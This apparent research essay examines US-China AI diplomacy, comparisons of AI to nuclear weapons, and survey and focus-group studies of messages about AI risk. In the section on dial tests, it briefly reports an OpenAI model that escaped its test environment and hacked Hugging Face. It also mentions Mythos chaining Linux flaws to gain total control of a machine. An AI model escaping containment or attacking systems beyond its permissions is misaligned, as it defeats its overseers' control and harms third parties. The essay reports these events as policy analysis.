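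The panel could help with one problem in Barrett's game, because governments that share an estimate of the risk have less reason to argue about whether a threshold exists. But it cannot supply knowledge that researchers do not have, and a government that opposed the panel's membership may not accept its conclusions.

The vote also revealed a disagreement about where to negotiate. Asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese spokesperson said China wants the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States is willing to talk to China but rejects global regulation, as Trump repeated in Shenzhen.

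### Narrow agreements and broad ones

The Lima statement, Bessent's account of Shenzhen and the Geneva decision suggest that states agree first where AI risk is narrow, military or close to nuclear weapons. This would make sense, because a rule about who decides to launch a missile covers a clearly defined decision and doesn't take a useful product away from anyone. American and Chinese officials have also spent decades thinking about accidental nuclear war.

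The order of events does not fit this pattern very well. The United States and China signed the broad Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Two weeks later their presidents could not agree on the narrow military ban that newspapers had predicted, and they took another year to agree on nuclear launch decisions. The incident channel, which covers an undefined range of AI problems, also came two months before the reported agreement on military decisions.

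Some states have also declined to endorse agreements on military AI. At a conference in Seoul in September 2024, China declined to endorse a document that included human control over nuclear weapons, which Xi accepted in Lima two months later. The type of risk was the same both times, so it doesn't easily explain China's change of position. Xi may have preferred to make the commitment directly to an American president, in a single sentence of his own choosing, instead of joining a long document that other governments had drafted. At the next conference on military AI, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration. The United States and China did not.

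The strongest counterexamples are binding agreements about broad, civilian risks. In September 2024 the United States, Britain, the EU and several other governments signed a Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It legally binds countries that ratify it, although each can choose how to apply it to private companies. It exempts national defense, so it covers the diffuse civilian risks of AI but not the military ones.

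The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, goes further. It is law in 27 countries, covers uses of AI from hiring to policing, and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, with fines for companies that do not comply. The Act shows that binding law can address a diffuse risk, but countries such as the United States and China may find it harder to agree on such a law because they do not share a parliament and a court, as EU members do.

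Governments have agreed readily when an agreement required little of them, whether it was broad, like the summit declarations, or narrow, like the Lima statement. They have accepted rules that require more mainly where they already had institutions to enforce them and no military rivalry with the other parties. A rule against autonomous weapons would be narrow, but it would require a lot of the countries developing them, and those countries have avoided one for 13 years.

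### Diffuse risk, rivalry and distrust

The EU legislated on AI in general before there were binding rules on autonomous weapons, even though autonomous weapons are a less diffuse problem. This suggests that rivalry does more than diffuseness to prevent binding rules, though the two cases differ in other ways as well. Autonomous weapons are also less clear-cut than they sound, because negotiators have to decide how much a commander must know about a target before people count as being in control.

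Rivalry between the United States and China is easy to document. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. After the meeting, Bessent said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. At almost the same time, he insisted that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. He may be right about that agreement, because a country can keep people in charge of major operations and still build better AI than its rival. A pause in training, however, would put the American lead at risk.

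Commercial interests reinforce this rivalry. George Chen, a consultant who attended the business meetings in Shenzhen, said that trade in farm goods was easier to advance than AI and chip controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Both governments can sell more soybeans or buy them more cheaply without weakening themselves. As in the ten-state game, restraint is harder to sustain when states must give up more for it, and missiles had no commercial market comparable to AI's.

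Rivalry does not fully explain the difficulty, because the United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile in 1972 and still limited their missiles. They had satellites that could count launchers. No satellite can show whether an officer approved a strike or only watched a screen while software chose the target, so the Shenzhen commitment depends on trust, and there is little of it. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that shortly before Trump's May visit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. A government that expects its rival to steal its models will also hesitate to show that rival how they fail.

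Diffuseness becomes a bigger obstacle once the two governments try to agree on details. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described the plans for the November dialogue after speaking with people close to the Chinese negotiators. One aim was to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behavior amounts to a serious loss of control. Yuyuan Tantian argued that later coordination would be impossible without a shared definition. The two sides would also have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report them. Unofficial experts from both countries had been working on the same problem. At a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, they used specific scenarios to compare their understanding of "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025).

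The weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 show why these definitions are difficult. The weaknesses could affect computers in both countries, which is a reason to share the discovery. But no model escaped or attacked anyone, so the discovery might not count as an incident. A government that learned the details first could also use them to spy on the other. A better definition could settle whether the United States has to send an alert in such a case, but the United States would still have to be willing to send it.

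## Comparing AI to nuclear weapons as a way to win support

People who want governments to restrain AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. Almost everyone already accepts that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so the comparison conveys the danger without a long explanation. It is also a frame, a way of presenting an issue that affects which causes, harms and remedies people think about. Nuclear history includes a secret crash program and an arms race as well as treaties, and people who want the United States to build AI faster cite it too.

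### The 2023 statement and the atomic agency

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories called for reducing this risk to be a global priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award for computer science. Meta's leaders had not signed.

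The Center for AI Safety wanted to make the worst risks of AI easier to talk about. Its *Statement on AI Risk* explains that it was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A researcher who privately worried about extinction could now see that her colleagues did too. Keeping the statement to one sentence helped, because every added clause would have given someone a reason not to sign. But it didn't commit the signatories to any policy, so the heads of three rival companies could sign it and go on competing.

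The sentence ranks AI beside nuclear war as a priority but doesn't claim that the two dangers work alike. In the headline of its press release, the center left out pandemics and described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said there that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and that AI needed the same level of effort. A pandemic resembles some AI risks more closely than a war does, because a pathogen copies itself and can spread without anyone deciding to attack. But nuclear weapons treaties are more famous than agreements on pandemics, and Hendrycks was asking for cooperation on that scale.

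Others proposed copying a particular nuclear institution. Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI called for an international agency on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to AI Frontiers, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, he recommended an international institution and gave the IAEA as a guiding example. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that the UN secretary-general made a similar proposal, and that Altman also suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. The two bodies are quite different, and a president could support a domestic regulator while refusing to let foreign inspectors into American data centers.

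### The Manhattan Project as a reason to race

American officials have used nuclear history to argue for developing AI quickly. Gibbons recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department posted on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet.

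The Manhattan Project is an attractive precedent for this purpose because it produced a working bomb within a few years. Comparing AI to it also changes what people are supposed to fear. The signatories of the 2023 statement were warning about the technology itself, whereas Wright warns that a rival could get it first and argues for building it to prevent that.

The nuclear precedent is misleading about who owns AI. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, pointed out that private companies hold the main intellectual property and make the main investments in AI, whereas the US government controlled the development of the bomb. An article in the South China Morning Post makes a similar objection to comparing the Manhattan Project with the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration plan to combine the resources of the Energy Department and technology companies.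 It says the American state has gone from owner to "mere tenant". Ownership also matters for reaching an agreement. Truman could offer to hand over American bombs in 1946 because his government had them. A president today would first have to impose the terms on several companies, although the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 without owning them.

The original race also rested partly on a mistake. American leaders feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash program because his advisers thought it would take too long to affect the war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive publication, concludes that seeking safety from AI by outpacing rivals is an illusion. The lesson applies only partly to China, which is unquestionably building advanced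 AI, but American officials could still be wrong about how hard it is racing toward superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Two years after the statement, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a situation they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither had a good reason to strike first. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through superintelligence can sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from seeking dominance that way.

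Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They say that states already have the means and the incentive to threaten each other's projects, and compare their analysis to that of Cold War strategists who studied mutual destruction without wanting it. The rest of their strategy, as Hatz summarizes it, is to make the United States more competitive in AI and keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors. So the document argues for both restraint and competition.

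*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising because, unlike a race, it would slow both sides down. But the paper also warns that threats of sabotage could escalate into war. If states protected their AI projects well enough against cyberattacks and other sabotage, they could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also calls it implausible that deterrence would stop AI progress permanently.

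The comparison to nuclear deterrence is weakest when a state has to decide whether to act. A missile launch is a definite event, even though warning systems can be wrong about one. A government watching a rival's data centers would have to judge when ordinary AI development had become a bid for dominance. The rival might judge this differently, and each side could then believe the other had broken the rules first.

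### Conservative arguments for restraint

Some conservatives have used the comparison to argue for control. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, a September column for the conservative site Townhall, Maness (2026) proposed applying the lessons of nuclear policy to AI in order to control existential risks and "ensure human accountability". The next day the conservative site WorldNetDaily published an objection, *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, in which Moratto (2026) wrote that only control "of the continuum" would produce a "plateau", and that a balance of power would not.

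Klyman and Piliero also say that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has no plateau. Once a country can destroy its enemy, more warheads add little, but better AI may keep increasing a country's advantage. If so, the United States and China may never reach a point where each has enough, as the United States and the Soviet Union roughly had when they limited their missiles in 1972.

On the left, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) treats the Manhattan Project as a cautionary tale about the "profound moral and political responsibility" of scientists. Writers in both camps can use nuclear history as a warning, but Maness draws on government policy and Common Dreams on the conscience of the people who build the technology. Their readers could easily end up supporting different bills.

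The historian Niall Ferguson made a much longer case at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford research center known for conservative scholarship. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) compares the current American lead in AI to the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His main example is Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model that found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months.

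Ferguson argues that Xi Jinping could reasonably fear an American cyberattack during that time and decide to act first. The obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and Taiwan's chip industry. China could do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports and challenging the United States to resist. To avoid such a crisis, Ferguson wants a new détente, like the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The United States and China would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to keep models like Mythos from spreading, much as the Cold War superpowers limited the spread of nuclear weapons. He also wants American AI companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

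Ferguson's timing is open to question. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, but thinks China needs them now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, and it rejected the Baruch Plan because it thought the plan would lock in the American lead. China could see a ban on spreading Mythos-level models the same way. Ferguson also wants the United States to restrain itself, but Chinese leaders would have to believe that it would, and by his own account Washington's stance on AI gives them little reason to.

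### Hatz's review of 43 works

Scholars have compared the two technologies more systematically. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and found more in the reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on the nuclear field. She excluded works that discussed the analogy but engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

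That is a sensible way to collect lessons, but it favors scholars who thought there were lessons to find. So the 43 works can't show what share of experts consider the comparison useful.

Hatz sorts comparisons between AI and nuclear technology into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. On early development, Toby Ord uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that even wartime secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind. Security researchers borrow ideas such as deterrence, while those studying institutions often start from the IAEA. Work on domestic regulation draws more on nuclear power plants than on weapons. One proposal is that AI developers should have to show that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, as nuclear safety rules require.

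These scholars most often say that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is intangible software, progresses unusually fast, comes mainly from private companies and is very hard to monitor. They also contrast the lack of agreement about AI risk with a consensus after Hiroshima. This difference is weaker than the others, since governments knew about Hiroshima in 1946 and still could not agree on what to do.

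Hatz argues that people can learn from comparing AI to nuclear weapons even where the two differ. Theories of deterrence and stability give people a vocabulary for describing competition over AI, including the ways it is unlike the Cold War. Failed nuclear policies can serve as warnings, as can successful ones that would not work for AI. For example, it is useful to explain why IAEA inspections would miss a copied model, even though the analogy fails there. Radical proposals from the 1940s also make it easier to discuss equally ambitious ones today, such as an international monopoly over computing resources.

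This defends the analogy well as a research method, but less well as a slogan. A voter who is told that AI is like the bomb hears only about the similarity, without the twenty pages a scholar can spend on the differences.

### What the critics say

Gibbons accepts the comparison for one purpose, to show the danger of leaving such large decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and in some other nuclear-armed countries more than one person makes the decision. This remedy would only partly apply to AI, because releasing a model has no close nuclear equivalent. Requiring a second person's approval might stop a reckless release, but it would not help either person predict what users will do.

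Gibbons also criticizes the Manhattan Project frame as one way nuclear analogies misdirect AI policy. She wants to create "space and time" for the US government to address the threats from advanced AI, but officials who think they are running a second Manhattan Project are likely to believe that extra time helps the enemy.

AI Frontiers' critique targets the non-proliferation system, which it describes as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, most of which come from one Taiwanese company that relies on machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have moved restricted chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A trained model is even easier to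 copy. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls have historically been far less effective for software and data than for physical goods.

The critique is also practical, since officials who spend years on an "IAEA for AI" have less time to work on safety standards in existing institutions. But AI Frontiers goes too far in declaring that AI is "not a weapon at all", because a general-purpose technology can evidently do some of what a weapon does. A year later, Ferguson reported that Mythos had linked several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, in a way that would give an attacker total control of a machine.

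Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack argue that the 2023 signatories compared AI to the wrong part of the nuclear danger. In the passage that CISAC reproduces, they say the all-or-nothing image of thermonuclear war dates from the early Cold War and ignores how the understanding of nuclear threats later developed. The AI harms they liken to nuclear winter include disinformation that sows distrust, algorithms that increase polarization, and synthetic media that make it harder to agree on what is real.

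Nuclear winter is the better analogy for these accumulating harms. It might also work politically, since Carl Sagan once explained it to the readers of a Sunday newspaper magazine. But nuclear winter would have a single cause, so avoiding nuclear war would prevent it. Polarization and distrust have many causes, and refraining from one act would not prevent them. The analogy also fits sudden loss of control poorly, so it too would give an incomplete picture of AI risk.

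### What the defenders reply

Defenders of the comparison mostly concede that AI and nuclear weapons differ but argue that nuclear experience is still useful. Panda (2026) writes in *Trust, but P(verify)* that efforts to verify limits on AI can benefit from the "long, difficult story" of nuclear verification. He argues that good verification keeps governments from planning for the worst case, and that the tedious work on definitions is critical. He recommends doing the technical preparation now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange among verification experts. Hatz cites a study by Mauricio Baker, which concludes that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than verifying some nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrate on chips and experts develop the methods early.

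Even Klyman and Piliero, who think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, still draw some lessons from nuclear history. The United States gave the Soviet Union technology for locking nuclear weapons with a code, because it was safer if nobody could use a Soviet weapon without permission. Klyman and Piliero suggest that the United States and China could share AI safety technology for the same reason.

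LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as was also true of nuclear weapons. This answers critics who think the analogy leads directly to a world agency. None of these replies deals with the officials who control the budgets and take the Manhattan Project as their model.

### Whether the comparison persuades anyone

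No published experiment seems to have tested whether comparing AI to nuclear weapons changes support for regulation or a treaty. Most American voters in the YouGov poll agreed with the 2023 statement, but YouGov did not show another group the same sentence without the mention of nuclear war, so the effect of the comparison is unknown. Researchers have tested other messages about AI risk, but their results cannot isolate this effect either.

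Researchers could test the comparison by randomly assigning people to read a warning about AI that mentions nuclear war, one that mentions pandemics, or one with no comparison. They could first measure existing attitudes, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did by asking people whether AI is a risk or an opportunity, how predictable its consequences are, whether it requires regulation, and whether their country should cooperate with others even at some cost to its sovereignty. After the warning, researchers should ask about support for both a treaty with China and a crash program to beat China. The comparison might increase support for both, perhaps among different people, and researchers who asked only about worry would count that result as a success.

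## What tests of messages about AI risk have found

Researchers and campaigners have tested many messages about AI by showing people different ones and comparing their reactions, but nobody seems to have isolated the effect of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. People who want stricter rules disagree about whether to lead with harms that voters already recognize, such as lost jobs and chatbots that endanger children, or with human extinction. Messages about present harms have mostly done better in tests so far, but that does not settle whether they would win support for the measures that people who fear extinction want most.

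### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues made the most direct comparison between present harms and extinction. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, known as MaxDiff, forces people to choose between messages, whereas people tend to give everything a high score on a rating scale.

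Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, appealing mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last on average, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics", which is slightly too strong, but it was the worst or second-worst for most groups.

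A ranking like this cannot show how many people a message would persuade, because the test had no control group and nobody could reject all four messages. The 18 themes would have been ranked from first to last whether all of them were useless or all were powerful.

Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One of the mental health messages came from an imaginary user who found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. That message did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. People picked the other two as best about as often as worst. A different writer might have produced a better message about extinction, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than its presentation.

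In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected the threat to it with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore be the most compelling of 18 and still lead people to retrain rather than take political action. The messages about children gave the most consistent results.

Internet search data are consistent with these findings. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the one-sentence statement of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. They also found that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. They caution that search data are volatile and do not predict lasting political activity.

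They also explain that nuclear war was different because, when *The Day After* was on television, many millions of people remembered cities in ruins after the Second World War, and nobody has a comparable memory of AI. This is plausible, but the film had little effect on opinions, which suggests that a shared memory may make a danger vivid while people still don't know what to do about it.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. Of the other two, one works for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take catastrophic risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings of extinction to fail. However, Seismic had concluded from earlier research that jobs and relationships were the best themes, and the new test confirmed that conclusion.

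### Messages about bias

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a much larger project with a stronger design. It involved 8,255 people, of whom 7,867 took part in three survey experiments. To measure each message's effect, the researchers randomly assigned people either to read a short message or to go straight to the questions. FrameWorks is a nonprofit that advises advocacy groups on communication, and it does not name a funder for this work.

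These messages were about bias rather than catastrophe. One example the institute recommends using is police software that learns from arrest records and sends more patrols to Black neighborhoods, where police have historically made more arrests because they patrolled more. The effects were small, and none that the institute published to support its recommendations was much larger than 7 percent. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5 percent higher than in the control group among people given a message that AI echoes the interests of powerful people. It was less than 2 percent higher among people given a message that AI echoes society's biases, with no reference to power.

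Those effects concern people's understanding of AI. The surveys also asked about support for specific policies, but the institute's charts do not show any change in that support. The experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so some participants answered before ChatGPT existed.

The FrameWorks Institute recommends telling people that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data, and that it is not aware or conscious in the way humans are. In its focus groups and interviews, people who had said that AI might one day take over seemed reassured by this. The institute counts that as a success because people who stop thinking about a takeover can think about what humans control, such as the choice of data.

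This should concern anyone who worries about loss of control, because the AI system in Bostrom's paperclip scenario needs only a goal and enough power to pursue it, whether or not it is conscious. A campaign against biased software could therefore reduce the fear that another campaign is trying to raise, even if both campaigns would support the same law on audits.

### Adding a real incident

The research firm Engagious recommends that messages about AI risk start with present harms and then move to catastrophe. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups that the firm held on four days in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage of a script as they listen. The firm does not say how many people took part or who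 paid for the research.

Engagious recommends that speakers start with current problems, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children. Speakers then describe a recent incident in which an AI system got out of control, and mention future catastrophe only after that. Its script ends with specific things the government could do.

In July, Engagious tested a script that supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, so in August the script instead told the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering.

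This fits what psychologists have found about vivid examples, but the firm changed several things at once. The August script also called AI dehumanizing, while the July script said that it made people dumber, and the August script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. The incident may well have made the difference, but testing that would require an experiment with two otherwise identical scripts.

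Participants supported the six measures in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Under three of them, the Energy Department would test AI systems, and companies would have to report incidents and have a "kill switch" to turn off their AI in a crisis. The other three were tighter export controls on chips, state safety laws if Congress did nothing, and more local say over data centers. Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

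Some of the conservative men in the focus group objected that US regulation would not bind China, and most of those who objected supported a binding international agreement. In polls, the fear of falling behind China usually makes Republicans less willing to slow AI development. A few men's responses don't outweigh the polls, but they suggest that the same fear can also be an argument for a treaty.

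### Whether extinction drives out other worries

News headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risk but no less concerned about the harm AI is already doing, which worried them more in any case. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a study of more than 10,000 participants that tested critics' frequent complaint that extinction warnings distract people from present harms.

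This is good evidence that rival campaigns do not have to compete for a fixed amount of worry about AI. We can infer little from it about mobilization, because people can become more concerned without acting. The result is also compatible with the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, because warnings of extinction can leave other messages unharmed and still be the least effective use of a campaign's money. An experiment on readers also does not show whether journalists and legislators, who have limited time, would neglect one danger to deal with another.

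A newer study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), also found that a frightening text can change opinions. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that it "thinks", changes how people see it, and found that this made little or no difference. The researchers recruited Americans online between January and May 2026, 815 of whom passed a reading test. The US National Science Foundation and the South Korean government funded the work.

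As a check on their method, Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. After reading the packet, people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The evidence for this change was overwhelming, but Hou and colleagues report it as a Bayes factor, which measures how strong the evidence for a change is, not how large the change was. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's views about humans losing control of AI.

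The same readers also became less confident that testing AI systems could prevent harm. Safety tests are among the measures that worried people most often propose, so an alarming message could make those proposals seem futile, or it could make people want stronger measures. The survey measured whether readers thought testing works, not whether they thought the government should require it, so either is possible.

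### How far views move

Even a long and direct argument about extinction moved an interested audience only a little on average. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. He then discussed his case for another 35 with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 51 percent to 57 percent. The change depended on how much they already knew about the subject:

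| Earlier familiarity with the subject | Attendees | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One attendee had heard nothing about it before.)

The result for newcomers suggests that people do not simply ignore talk of extinction. But these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their group began with estimates as high as everyone else's. The study had no control group. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Soares also co-wrote the study. In the expert group, only two people changed their minds.

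On the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson reports a similar result from a pilot study. After reading a three-minute article about superintelligence, 52 percent of participants said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. This is weak evidence, because people asked whether an article has changed their minds can easily guess what answer the researcher hopes for.

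Warnings about jobs do not always work either. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while the others read no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing work. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than claims of imminent disruption. None of the dates meaningfully changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or other government responses.

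By contrast, the pessimistic statement that Battiston and colleagues tested raised demand for intervention. Perhaps this was because it included a promise to protect workers, while Menon and Zhang gave people a date but no plan. People may be more willing to demand action when they know what the action would be. That would also explain why the conservatives in the Engagious groups preferred specific measures to regulation in general.

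Persuading more people that AI is likely to cause human extinction may not be enough to make it a political priority for them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of registered voters in a poll that ended in June thought such an extinction was likely. Nearly all of them, 25 percent of the whole sample, did not put AI among their top two issues.

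### Results by party

Some messages appeal to voters of both parties. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which had already campaigned against overriding state AI laws. The survey showed people statements by five public figures without naming the speakers. The most popular was Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment", which 60 percent of voters agreed with. Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against "the working man" had 44 percent agreement. Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 percent disagreed.

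The pope's sentence asks very little of anyone except AI developers, which probably helped. It would be hard to write a bill from it.

Toscano and Stone also randomly assigned each person a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Support for limits on state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, including among Republican voters, but not in the other states.

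This seems to conflict with the finding that most Trump voters want the federal government to set the rules for AI. The wording may explain the difference, since a voter can like having one national standard but dislike the federal government stopping her state from acting, though preemption involves both.

Toscano and Stone advise taking people's reports about their own votes "with a grain of salt". Each person also judged one position in isolation, whereas a real candidate has views on other issues, such as the economy and immigration, and most voters already prefer one party.

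In the three-country experiment, Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in how people on the left and right reacted to statements about AI and jobs. Together with the candidate experiment, this suggests that the parties have not yet led their voters to disagree about AI's effects on jobs and children. The two experiments do not show that this would remain true after a hard-fought campaign.

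### From opinions to action

People say they will act much more often than they do. In the same experiment, almost 43 percent of participants said they intended to sign one of the petitions on AI, but only about 3 percent of the sample signed on Change.org. A campaign that counted intentions would have overestimated its support by a factor of about fourteen. Participants had to wait until the end of the survey for the link, which probably reduced the number of signatures.

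The effects also faded. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups that had read different statements no longer differed in the policies they wanted. The Italian province of Bolzano funded the research. The researchers had published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results they liked.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites research in other fields where a message's effect on attitudes did not match its effect on behavior. So the message that changes the most minds may not produce the most calls to Congress. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages would make them act. This comes closer to measuring action than asking about worry does, but people may be poor judges of what would make them act.

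In an election campaign, messages about AI risk would also face opposing messages. Engagious tested a script in favor of AI, and participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. But an industry group with more than $100 million could hire people to write a more persuasive script, such as one arguing that strict rules would give China the lead in AI.

Advocates on every side pay for tests, and what they want from a message affects what they measure. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democrats, surveyed 6,594 people in March about AI and the cost of living. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a response from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called the resulting report "a Democratic Party messaging document" because its last slide identified the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". ITIF has its own position in this debate, and a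 survey can be accurate even if a party finds it useful. But a message that wins votes for one party could make cross-party agreement harder, because the other party may well become less willing to vote for the same bill.

### Would a coalition built on jobs and children help prevent catastrophe?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for damage and protection for whistleblowers. Legislators might pass these measures to protect children, but the people who run the tests and audits could later look for dangerous capabilities too. The researchers compare AI to the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting political cause. They consider a movement focused on extinction difficult to build and possibly counterproductive.

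The best support for this comes from Toscano and Stone, who asked when an AI company should face major fines or penalties:

| What the AI system does | Voters in favor of major penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
| Causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gives a student incorrect help with studying | 43% |

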